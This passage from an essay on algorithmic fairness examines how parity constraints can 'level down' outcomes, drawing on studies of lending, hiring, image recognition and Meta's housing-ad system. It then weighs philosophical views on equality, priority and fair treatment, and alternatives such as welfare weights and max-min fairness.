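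Yang and colleagues give a general condition under which this happens. Imagine charging the lender for each percentage point of the gap and slowly raising the charge. At 0.3 per point, refusing the middling applicants becomes cheaper than paying. Accepting the weak applicants becomes worthwhile only at 3.3. If, as here, the lender would refuse everyone who looks like group A before accepting anyone new who looks like group B, the gap must close while the lender is still only refusing people, so neither group's approval rate can rise.

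If the order is reversed, the lender only adds loans, so neither group's approval rate can fall. For example, if the weak applicants had a 65% chance of repaying, accepting all of them would cost the lender 3, which is less than refusing the middling ones would cost, so it would approve all 200 applicants. Both groups would still be slightly worse off, because each new loan would lose the borrower 0.05 on average.

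Many populations fit neither pattern. In these populations, a group can lose approvals when a regulator asks for a slightly smaller gap but gain them when it asks for a much smaller one.

### Hiring by hair length

Group-blind rules can also reach parity by using features that are irrelevant to the decision. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use group membership to train a model but not to make decisions. They simulated 2,000 job applicants. Past employers had hired on experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of experience and women five. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring.

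The researchers then trained a model with Zafar and colleagues' limit on the covariance between group and score. The model came close to equal hiring rates by favouring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom past employers would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience for past employers to have hired them.

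They found a milder version of this in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at an American university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. In the half of the records they had set aside for testing, the fairness constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of the 43 applicants were women whose other features were more typical of men. The features predicted sex only weakly.

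A group-blind rule can't avoid some of this harm, because it can favour women only by disadvantaging people who don't seem likely to be women. Separate cut-offs for each group avoid it, and Lipton and colleagues prove that they are at least as accurate as any group-blind rule with the same acceptance rates.

A fairness constraint on a group-blind rule can also create a bad incentive for an employer to collect information such as hair length, which predicts an applicant's sex but has no bearing on the work. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a rule that reaches parity by favouring applicants in human-computer interaction, a field that more women have historically chosen, over applicants in machine learning. This puts a woman who applies to work in machine learning at a disadvantage, and the paper warns that such a rule could amplify the injustice it was meant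 to correct.

Part of the harm that Lipton and colleagues found comes from the method used to impose demographic parity, not from parity itself. On a census dataset, the model with the covariance limit predicted a high income for 7% of women and 24% of men, compared with 8% and 25% without the limit. Both groups lost favourable predictions and the gap did not shrink, so the limit failed to impose parity. With separate cut-offs for women and men, women's rate could have been 53% of men's instead of 29%, at the same accuracy.

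### Constraints written for proxy groups

Many companies have no record of people's group membership, even for training models. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, suggest applying the fairness constraint to proxy groups instead, for example by using surnames in place of ethnicity. They also use a geometric picture to explain how this can go wrong.

Each possible model can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its weights. The models that are fair to the real groups form one region, and those fair to the proxy groups form another. Training without a constraint produces the most accurate model, which may be outside both regions. If accuracy falls at the same rate in every direction from that point, adding the proxy constraint moves the model to the nearest point in the proxy region.

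Gupta and colleagues prove that if the two regions are convex and overlap, this move never takes the model further from the overlap. It can still take the model further from being fair to the real groups. Suppose a model has two weights, and the most accurate values are 1 and 0. The model is fair to the real groups if the first weight is at most 0, and fair to the proxy groups if the weights add up to at least 3. The nearest model that is fair to the proxy groups has weights 2 and 1. It is closer to the models that meet both conditions, but its distance from the nearest model that is fair to the real groups has doubled from 1 to 2.

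If the regions don't overlap, even the guarantee disappears, and the constraint can reduce both accuracy and fairness. But if the proxy groups are similar enough to the real ones, the constrained model may be fair to both sets of groups, although it usually loses more accuracy than it would with a constraint on the real groups.

In the experiments, proxies mostly helped. One model recommended local businesses, and the researchers wanted the share it recommended in each size category to match the share in the data. They used the number of photos users had uploaded as a proxy for a business's size. This reduced the average error from 9.3 to 6.6 percentage points and barely changed accuracy. Using the real sizes would have reduced the error to 0.3 points.

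More surprisingly, on a census dataset, a constraint on race also improved this kind of fairness between men and women, and a constraint on sex improved it between races. But these proxies barely helped when the researchers required equal opportunity instead. The damage in the geometric picture is therefore possible, but these experiments do not show that it is common. It also arises from constraining the wrong groups, which is a problem of implementation.

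### Evidence from trained models

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, blame levelling down on how developers choose between models. A condition such as equal opportunity requires equal rates but allows them to be high or low, and developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets it. As with a bank's cut-offs, that usually means changing doubtful decisions in both groups, accepting more people in the group with the lower rate and rejecting more in the other. Closing the gap only by raising the lower rate would mean changing decisions about which the model was more confident, which would reduce accuracy further.

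A hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary checks. If a gap remains, they can remove it by flagging fewer white patients. This second step leaves more white patients' cancers undetected and helps no Black patients.

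The example depends on the hospital having enough follow-up care for everyone. If it could monitor only a fixed number of people, each place taken from a white patient could go to a Black patient. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to making one group worse off when the other group's gain does not require it, so their objection would not apply to such a transfer.

They also ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both cases the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the other group's fell. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the fall was necessary. They complain that developers usually report only the gap between groups, so readers can't see who gained and who lost.

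*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that Russell also worked on, found a more extreme problem in image recognition. It tested a wide range of fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of celebrities. The models had to recognise features such as eyeglasses, and the study compared their accuracy for men and for women. Every existing method it tested reduced accuracy for both groups, and the gap narrowed because the group with better results lost more.

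This happens because large neural networks can memorise their training data. Once a network classifies every training photo correctly, its error rate on those photos is zero for both groups, so it satisfies any constraint that limits the gap between their error rates. Applying such a constraint to the training photos then does nothing to correct differences on new photos, which depend on how well the network generalises to each group.

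Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows instead because the methods make the model worse in general. A model that guesses at random has equal error rates for every group, so anything that makes a model worse can bring it closer to equality. They could not analyse every method formally, but they suspect that some add noise to training and others add unsuitable artificial images.

They tried to improve generalisation by creating new training images from blends of similar photos. With 10,000 original images, accuracy for the worse-off group rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23 to 25 points. A developer who looked only at that gap would have preferred the methods that made both groups worse off.

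These losses come from a poor implementation, because the constraint was imposed on data where it had no useful effect. Simpler models usually make mistakes even on their training data, so a constraint can shift errors from one group to the other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked for levelling down in models that use tabular data about income, credit, reoffending and similar subjects. They tested eight fairness methods on 32 tasks, each involving a single characteristic such as sex, and ran each of the 256 combinations 20 times.

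| Change in the share of people given the favourable outcome | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Significant rise | 7.4% of cases | 64.1% of cases |
| No significant change | 40.6% | 32.8% |
| Significant fall | 52.0% | 3.1% |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern and contrast it with the findings on images. Both groups suffered a significant fall in at most eight of the 256 cases. The pattern resembles what Yang and colleagues' theorem predicts for group-aware rules, where the rates move in opposite directions.

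However, "zero-sum" is too strong. In a third of the cases, the unprivileged group saw no significant change, so the privileged group may sometimes have lost without the unprivileged group gaining. The researchers also count every favourable decision as a benefit, including a loan to someone who will default. When they applied the newest of the eight methods only to the unprivileged group, that group benefited and the privileged group did not lose. Compared with applying the method to everyone, overall accuracy was similar and the total share of favourable decisions was only about one percentage point higher.

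### Housing advertisements on Meta

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is a 2022 settlement between Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and the US Department of Justice, which had alleged that Meta discriminated in delivering housing advertisements. Meta's algorithms may show an ad mostly to one sex or race even when the advertiser targets a balanced audience. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to make the mix of people who see an ad closer to the mix the advertiser targeted.

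The settlement counts impressions, or showings of an ad. For each housing ad, Meta compares each group's share of the ad's impressions with its share of all ad impressions that the target audience received in the previous 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs. If women received half of all impressions but 60% of those for a particular ad, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. This is roughly the share of the ad's impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two sets of shares to match.

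Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a variance by sex of at most 10%, and 81% must have a variance by race of at most 10%. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It also bids on advertisers' behalf in an automated auction for each user's attention. The new system raises or lowers those bids to shift impressions towards the required shares.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies several weaknesses in these terms. If men and women should have equal shares, Meta could achieve a variance of zero by showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Small and large campaigns also count equally, so Meta could meet the target for race while exempting the largest 19% of ads, though the researchers do not claim that it does. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads,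 which they used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. Finally, the settlement does not prevent Meta from reaching equality by showing an ad to fewer people in every group.

To see what the system does in practice, the researchers ran the same ads with and without it. Meta applies it to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would break Meta's rules, so the researchers advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. They tested each of the six ads for race and for sex on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

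In all 18 comparisons by race, the system reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10%. This test slightly favours Meta, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's target shares and estimated them from the average results of the ads that used the system. By sex, the variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 ads.

But ads that used the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Since every ad had the same budget, the two figures largely measure the same effect. The researchers examined the hair product ad more closely because they expected Meta to show it mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, the system reduced the ad's reach in both groups. In a fifth comparison, one group lost many viewers without a corresponding gain for the other. Imana and colleagues later corrected an error in the figures for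 men, which did not change their conclusions.

These were small experiments. Each ad ran for one day on a $20 budget, and the system took a few hours to have any effect, so a longer campaign might give different results. The two ads in each pair had separate audiences to stop them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. The finding that both groups lost comes from only one of the six ads.

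The researchers then split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In another 36 comparisons, the split budget usually reached more Black people, more white people, more men and more women, at a lower cost per person. Few advertisers know enough about their audiences to do this themselves, but Meta already estimates users' race and could split the budget for them.

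Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta's implementation caused the higher costs and lower reach, and that the settlement's goals did not require them. The evidence partly supports this, since a cruder method, splitting the budget equally between groups, reached more people in every group. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, so some ads delivered with this method might miss the settlement's targets. The comparison was also with Meta's system, not ordinary delivery, so it doesn't show whether splitting the budget would remove all of the loss or only some of it. The settlement is also partly responsible, because it limited the gap between groups but set no minimum for the number of people an ad should reach.

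## Is it right to accept the cost?

Whether losses like these are acceptable depends partly on how morally binding a fairness condition is. Some people treat equal rates as a requirement nobody may break, however large the loss. Others treat equality as one good among several, worth some loss but not an unlimited one. People who hold these different views can support the same policy today and disagree once the losses change.

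### A limit or a weight

The philosopher Robert Nozick called the strict kind of requirement a side constraint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint limits what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. If the ban on killing innocent people is a side constraint, nobody may kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two, although doing so would mean fewer killings. Nozick left open whether side constraints hold when the alternative is a catastrophe, but ordinary gains never outweigh them.

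An exact parity condition works like a side constraint, which must be met whatever the cost. At the second bank, closing the gap in approval rates costs 0.5 units per percentage point. If each loan to a weak applicant lost 0.7 units instead of 0.5, the cost would rise to 0.7 per point, and the bank would still have to close the whole gap. Someone who valued each point at 0.6 would close all 30 points at the lower cost and none at the higher one. With a slack of five points, the bank would still have to get within five points whatever the cost.

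The shadow price therefore shows how highly a regulator must value equality if it is balancing equality against other goods, as it claims. Requiring exact parity at the second bank implies that the last point of equality is worth at least 0.5. If the regulator imposes the same requirement on another lender, where the shadow price is ten times as high, then it either values equality at far more than 0.5 a point or isn't balancing at all.

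Equal approval rates fit Nozick's idea of a side constraint poorly. His constraints protect individuals, each of whom can demand not to be used merely as a means. No applicant has an obvious right to a particular approval rate for their group, and a bank can satisfy demographic parity by refusing everyone. A ban on using race, or the same cut-off for everyone, fits better because each applicant can demand it for themselves.

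### When everyone would prefer the other policy

Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that anyone who gives weight to equality, or to anything else besides individuals' welfare, must sometimes prefer a policy that is worse for everybody.

Let F be the score that an evaluator gives to each possible state of the world. The theorem assumes that F changes gradually as people get more of a good they all want, such as money. If F gives weight to something besides welfare, there must be two states, x and y, such that each person is as well off in x as in y but F(x) is higher than F(y). If everyone in y then gets a little more money, the resulting state, z, is better for everyone than x. But if the payments are small enough, F(z) is still close to F(y) and therefore below F(x), so the evaluator prefers x to z.

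Suppose ten of the second bank's applicants in group B had exactly a two-thirds chance of repaying. On average, lending to them would make no difference to their welfare or to the bank's. An evaluator who puts any value on equal approval rates would want them to get the loans, and might value the smaller gap in approval rates at $200. If refusing them saved $100 in paperwork, and the bank shared the saving with all 200 applicants, the bank and every applicant would prefer the refusals, but the evaluator would still prefer the loans because $200 is more than the $100 saved.

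With the second bank's original figures, dropping demographic parity would save the bank 15 units. It could pay 0.05 to each of the 200 applicants, keep 5 for itself, and leave everybody with better prospects than under parity. But some applicants would still end up worse off. Of the 30 weak applicants who get loans under parity, 15 would repay and would be better off with the loan than with the payment. They could object to the change afterwards, though nobody could have identified them beforehand.

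An exact constraint doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption of gradual change, because even a tiny breach rules out a policy. But if the constraint requires the ten loans, the lender still can't refuse them, no matter how much everyone would gain from the refusal.

In a comment on the theorem, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted the proof but argued that it establishes less than the original paper's title suggests. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's interests into one ranking, usually take welfarism to require that decisions within a society depend only on its members' welfare, and that their welfare be combined in the same way in every society. The theorem supports the first requirement, but it supports the second only with further assumptions, such as that the ranking of two options never depends on a third.

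This leaves room for people who care about past injustice. Suppose one society counts gains to group B double because earlier governments discriminated against it, while another society with no such history counts everyone's gains equally. Both compare policies only by their effects on welfare, and neither ever prefers a policy that is worse for everyone, even though history determines the weights. In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed with the technical point but called it irrelevant to their purpose. They were criticising principles such as "the punishment should fit the crime", which distinguish between policies in a single society even if each person is equally well off under both. Their criticism therefore applies to preferring equal approval rates for their own sake, but not to giving extra weight to group B's welfare.

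Chang had already proposed another solution in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), which treats fairness as a right that people can waive. Everyone is entitled to the fairest available policy, which may be replaced only by one that everyone prefers. Kaplow and Shavell objected that a tiny saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness, but Chang replied that this could happen only if everyone agreed. Oddly, the proposal can make the ranking of two policies depend on whether a third is available, because what people will accept depends on what they could otherwise insist on. Chang thinks this dependence is part of taking such rights seriously.

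Chang also doubts that the theorem matters much in practice, because a policy that everyone prefers is hard to find and verify. For fairness constraints, this is probably right about whole populations. More often, the protected group loses and some other people are unaffected, and to judge those cases we need a view about the distribution of welfare.

### Equality that benefits nobody

Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1995) distinguishes several such views. Telic egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Most of them also care about other things. If everyone could be at a welfare level of 150, or half could be at 199 and half at 200, almost all of them would choose the second, because it contains much more welfare and hardly any inequality.

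Parfit's levelling-down objection applies even to these moderate egalitarians. If inequality is bad in itself, any change that removes it must be an improvement in at least one way. At the second bank, equal opportunity cuts group A's gain from 42 to 25 and leaves group B's at 21. A telic egalitarian can call this change bad overall, but must also call it good in one way, because the gap shrinks from 21 to 4. In Parfit's starker case, the same view implies that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better than leaving only some people blind, even though it would not help the blind. Many people find that impossible to believe. Parfit (2012) later argued that egalitarians can't answer the objection by pointing to their overall verdict, since a theory can give the right verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

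In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that levelling down makes things better in one respect, a conclusion that Parfit's critics of equality find absurd. Temkin argues that much of the objection's force comes from the assumption that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody. To test this, Temkin imagines an afterlife in which the saints do well but the worst murderers do even better. This is worse for nobody than an afterlife in which the murderers do worse than the saints, yet many people think there is something bad about it. If justice can matter without benefiting anyone, perhaps equality can too. Temkin thinks equality matters to some extent but is not all that matters, and would not blind anybody for its sake.

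The afterlife example refutes the general assumption, but it doesn't show that equality is one of the exceptions. Someone can believe that murderers deserve to do badly and still see nothing good in making innocent people worse off. To show that equality is an exception, Temkin relies on the further claim that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.

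Parfit's alternative is the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, the priority view is concerned with how badly off people are in absolute terms, not how they compare with others. It can justify a lower total gain. If a policy raised group B's gain from 21 to 25 and lowered group A's from 42 to 36, the total would fall by 2, but the policy would be worth adopting if gains to group B counted more than one and a half times as much as gains to group A. The priority view can never justify lowering group A's gain when nobody else benefits.

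Temkin, drawing on an argument by Ingmar Persson, denies that this gives the priority view a decisive advantage. Suppose we can give ten units of welfare to someone at 20 or to someone at 100. On the priority view, giving them to the person at 20 produces a better outcome, although the benefit is the same size in both cases. Like egalitarians, its supporters therefore believe that the value of an outcome depends on more than how much people gain. That weakens one argument for preferring priority to equality, but the two views still differ on the levelling-down cases.

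These philosophers were discussing how well off people are, while most fairness conditions equalise decisions or errors. Equalising those can make welfare less equal. Demographic parity at the second bank equalises approval rates but widens the gap in gains from 21 to 36, so even a telic egalitarian who cares about welfare has reason to oppose it. Screening every group for diabetes at the same rate likewise takes useful tests away from the groups at greatest risk. Temkin's defence of equality could support equal opportunity at the second bank, which narrows the gap in gains, but it can't support these two policies. Defending equal approval rates as good in themselves, whatever their effect on welfare, would take a separate argument.

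Parfit also describes deontic egalitarians, who object to unjust treatment and not to inequality as such. They might say that members of group B have a claim to be raised to group A's level, but no claim to have group A lowered to theirs. This view avoids the levelling-down objection only if the thing being raised is good for people. If the second bank met equal opportunity by raising group B's rate, group B's gain would drop from 21 to about 3.

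### The same cut-off or the same mistakes

If fairness is about treatment, people still disagree about what equal treatment means. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think it usually means a common cut-off, so that people with the same risk get the same decision. They draw on the economist Gary Becker's idea of taste-based discrimination, in which a decision maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with certain people. A lender does this if it demands a higher chance of repayment from Black applicants, but not if it applies the same cut-off to everyone, even if its approval rates then differ by race.

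They find support in American law on disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a group without mentioning it. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against the company, regardless of its motives, because the diploma had little to do with the work. The law therefore allows a standard that selects groups at unequal rates if the standard is justified.

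Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't treat the common cut-off as a side constraint either. They would consider separate cut-offs where different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, or where a diverse student body might benefit every student. Their position depends partly on consequences, so they can't rule out a departure from a common standard simply because the standard is common.

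The rival view focuses on the people harmed by mistakes. A harmless defendant in jail may not care that the court used one cut-off for everybody. If courts jail harmless Black defendants twice as often as harmless white ones, the mistakes mainly harm one group. But a court can't see who is harmless, so it can only treat people alike based on how risky they look, not on what they would have done. Much of the disagreement depends on whether fairness means comparing people by what the decision maker could know or by what was true of them.

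Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises using predictive accuracy to measure fairness. If a score of seven means the same thing for Black and white defendants, a judge can use it to decide what to believe about each of them. But fairness usually concerns what the judge should do, which also depends on how bad it is to jail a harmless person or release a dangerous one. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. A large difference between the groups' ratios may be a sign that somebody has treated mistakes against one group as less serious.

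In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and half the false negative rate for white defendants. But a difference like this can arise even when the decision maker weighs mistakes the same way for both groups. At the first bank, which used the same cut-off and the same stakes for everyone, the ratio was 1.9 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Hellman accepts that unequal ratios are not unfair in themselves, but presents them as a reason to suspect unfairness.

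If unequal rates are only a reason to suspect prejudice, they support an investigation better than they support a constraint. Parfit makes a similar point about people who divide public goods equally only to avoid favouritism. If they honestly try to divide the goods equally and the shares come out unequal by accident, that motive gives them no reason to correct the result. A regulator who wants equal rates only as protection against prejudice is in the same position once an audit has found the cut-offs, estimates and records to be sound. If such an audit is impossible, a crude rule about rates could be the best protection available.

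### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) goes further than Hellman and argues that calibration is the only one of eleven proposed statistical conditions for fair predictions that might be necessary. To support this, Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the mark, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the chance is above one-half.

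Suppose there are 20 people in each room, each with one coin. In Room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance of heads and eight have a 12.5% chance. In Room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. On average, ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal.

| Average result | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads predicted | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong among coins that land tails | 30% | 40% |
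| Wrong among coins that land heads | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong among all predictions | 20% | 40% |

No algorithm could predict these coins better, and this one doesn't use the person's room to make its predictions. It still violates demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity. The rates differ because the chances in Room A are further from one-half, an effect called infra-marginality. If the algorithm is fair, none of those conditions can be necessary for fairness. The impossibility theorems about conflicting criteria would then be less alarming, because they would no longer show that every prediction must be unfair to somebody.

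Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi reply that people are not like coins, an objection Hertweck (2023) summarises in *People are not coins*. Each coin has its own true chance, so the algorithm never has to judge one person by another's record. A bank or a court usually estimates a person's chance from what similar people did in the past. The four argue that this difference matters morally, so conditions that are unnecessary for the coins may still be necessary for predictions about people.

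To see why it might matter, suppose the marks in Room B have worn off. The algorithm has to give all 20 people there a 50% chance, which is calibrated. If the organisers charge a fee to anyone with a chance of at least 50%, the ten people with 40% coins pay because of the others in their room. Nobody in Room A has this problem. The complaint seems reasonable, but equalising the error rates would not restore the marks and could cause new mistakes about people in Room A.

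Hedden's argument also applies only to predictions, and a fair prediction can still lead to an unfair decision. A government might accept that a bank's estimates are fair and still want it to lend more to a group that earlier governments kept poor. That is a claim about how to distribute loans, which the coin example doesn't settle.

### Whose objective, and whose loss

Critics of the cost framing, such as A. Feder Cooper and Ellen Abrams in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021), object to treating accuracy as a neutral goal and fairness as a subtraction from it. Accuracy is measured against records from an unequal society, so a model that reproduces those records well may preserve that society's inequalities.

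Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe make a related argument in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021). They say that standard definitions of fairness accept unequal treatment if people differ in merit, but that merit usually means usefulness to the decision maker. The first bank refuses applicants with an even chance of repaying because it loses $300 on a default. If it recovered more of the money and lost only $100, it would lend to anyone with more than a one-third chance, and the same applicants would count as creditworthy. Approval rates would then be 85% in group A and 65% in group B, so the gap would shrink from 30 points to 20 although no applicant had changed.

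Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, adds that many definitions treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. This is a reasonable description of Becker's concept, which the case for a common cut-off draws on. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare, both between and within groups. A rule that approves two groups at the same rate can still give all the loans in each group to its richest members.

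An optimisation objective can cause harm even without a fairness constraint. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used American health algorithm that was meant to find patients with high needs but used their medical costs as a stand-in for need. The algorithm favoured white patients, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed. Extra help for Black patients would have been an improvement when measured against need, but it would have looked like a cost of fairness when measured against predicted spending.

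These criticisms weaken many of the figures for the price of fairness. Parity costs the first bank $1,500, but this is a weak moral objection to it, since the loss may be worth imposing on the bank's owners if applicants benefit. A lower accuracy score is also a weak objection when the records are unreliable.

They do much less to answer the cases in which the protected group loses. Asian patients go without tests that would have helped them, and borrowers in group B take loans that leave them worse off on average. These are harms to the people the constraint is meant to protect, not lost profits. Under Kasy's own proposal, to judge decisions by their effects on welfare, these results would count against the constraint. The patients and borrowers also have a complaint that does not depend on how anyone else is treated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* includes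 such non-comparative complaints in the debate, whether or not they are strictly about fairness, and a parity condition does nothing to address them.

The critics can still reply that the harm depends on circumstances that people could change, such as how badly a default hurts the borrower. But parity does not make a default less harmful, so imposing it before those circumstances change leaves the borrowers to bear the risk.

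A better defence is that a constraint may push the decision maker to make changes it would not otherwise make. The rent records in the earlier example would raise the second bank's profit by 38.5 without a fairness condition, but by 43 under demographic parity. If the records cost 40, the bank would buy them only under parity. Group B's gain would then be 45.5, more than twice the 21 it gets without the condition, and group A would gain slightly as well. If the records cost 50, the bank would not buy them in either case, and group B's gain under parity would be 6.

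## Ways to pursue equity without a parity constraint

A parity rule fixes a rate but lets the bank choose whose loans will produce it. A regulator who wants group B to gain could pursue that goal more directly by giving that group's gains more weight, making the worst-off group as well off as possible, forbidding losses to any group, or improving the bank's information.

### Giving some people's gains more weight

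Economists usually treat equity as one of the things a planner wants, not as a restriction on how to get them. In Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, the planner has a limited number of places and maximises a weighted total. In terms of the loan example, this is

w_A × (gain of group A) + w_B × (gain of group B).

If w_B is twice w_A, one unit gained in group B counts as much as two in group A. The best rule is to rank everyone by weighted expected gain and fill the places from the top. Each group again has its own cut-off, which is lower for the group with the higher weight.

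The weights affect only these cut-offs. Rambachan and colleagues prove that a planner who cares about equity still wants the most accurate predictions available. That planner would let the model use group membership and learn even from biased records, as long as they contained some information. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from college admissions in which predictions that use race can improve both equity and efficiency.

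At the second bank, no positive weight on group B's gains changes any decision. A loan to a weak applicant loses the borrower and the bank 0.5 each on average, and a higher weight only makes the borrower's loss count for more. Group B's gain stays at 21.

Weights matter when the bank can't lend to every strong applicant. Suppose it could make only 60 loans but had 90 strong applicants, and lending to any 60 of them would bring a total gain of 42. If w_B is even slightly above w_A, the bank should lend to all 30 strong applicants in group B and to 30 in group A. Each group then gains 21, and approval rates are equal without reducing the total gain.

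Weights can also justify loans that a bank would refuse. If a default costs a borrower $200, the first bank's loans to people with an even chance of repaying would leave each borrower $50 better off on average and lose the bank $50 per loan. A regulator who values a dollar gained in group B more than a dollar of bank profit would want the bank to make these loans to people in group B. If a default costs a borrower $600, both the borrowers and the bank lose on average, so no weight can justify the loans.

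### Paying for diversity

A planner may also care about who receives something, apart from how much they gain. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) studies free rides to court. In the United States, a person who misses a court date can be arrested and jailed, and some people miss theirs because they can't get there. The paper uses records from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, to estimate who would get rides if the office spent its budget to get as many court appearances as possible. With $50,000 a year, it would spend $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse.

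To let a planner object to this, they maximise

average value of the decisions − Σ λ × |average spending on a group − average spending overall|,

where the sum runs over the groups and λ is the price the planner puts on each group's gap. This is still a linear programme. The solver replaces each absolute value with a new unknown that must be at least as large as the gap in either direction. Problems with 1,000 kinds of people, ten groups and five possible decisions took one or two seconds to solve.

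Financial incentives for lenders can hurt the group they are meant to help if they reward loans instead of the group's gains. Suppose a regulator pays the second bank 0.6 for every loan in group B. This exceeds the loss of 0.5 on a weak applicant, so the bank lends to all 100 people in the group, and the group's gain falls from 21 to −14. If the regulator instead charges the bank 0.6 for each percentage point of the gap, the bank stops at 60 loans and the group's gain falls to 6.

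Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a similar transport scheme in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents and a budget of $10,000. Rides cost $5 a mile, Black residents lived further from the courthouse on average, and everyone with a voucher attended. The scheme that maximised attendance produced 730 extra appearances and gave Black residents about 30% of the vouchers. Giving them half reduced the extra appearances to 710, an average of about one fewer for each percentage point added to their share. The first few points probably reduce attendance by less than that and the last few by more, since attendance changes fairly little near its maximum.

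The researchers asked 144 Americans to choose a scheme, and only 19% chose the one with the most appearances. The most common choice was an equal split, though many people wanted to give Black residents more than half. A later survey of 297 people for *Learning to Be Fair* used a different simulation and asked about spending. Democrats and Republicans both preferred roughly equal spending on average, but people within each party disagreed widely.

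These surveys are decent evidence that most people would give up some appearances for a more equal division, but weaker evidence that they favour exact equality. In the later survey, equal spending was the middle of five options, and people who are unsure may tend to choose the middle. The researchers reversed the order for some respondents, but equal spending was still in the middle.

Choosing the weight still takes a value judgement, as Rosenfeld and Xu point out. One approach is to ask which rule people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew who they would be. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, show that this differs fundamentally from the usual fairness criteria, which start from named groups and compare their statistics. At the second bank, a person who didn't know their group and cared about their average gain would choose the original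 rule, because both groups gain most from it.

### Maximising the position of the worst-off group

Max-min fairness appears to avoid the choice of weights. The planner maximises

the smaller of (gain of group A) and (gain of group B),

or, for predictions, minimises the largest group error. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro do this by searching over weights. Each set of weights on the groups' errors has its own best model. If the achievable errors form a convex set, every point on the Pareto frontier is best for some set of weights, so the search looks for the weights whose best model has the lowest maximum error.

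With 60 loans, max-min fairness also chooses 30 for each group. With unlimited loans, it keeps the second bank's original rule, as described earlier.

Minimising the maximum group error leads to equal errors only when equality is Pareto efficient. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) contains a short proof that if a model with equal errors is on the Pareto frontier, it also has the lowest possible maximum error. If another model had a lower maximum, every group's error would be below the common level, so the first model could not be on the frontier.

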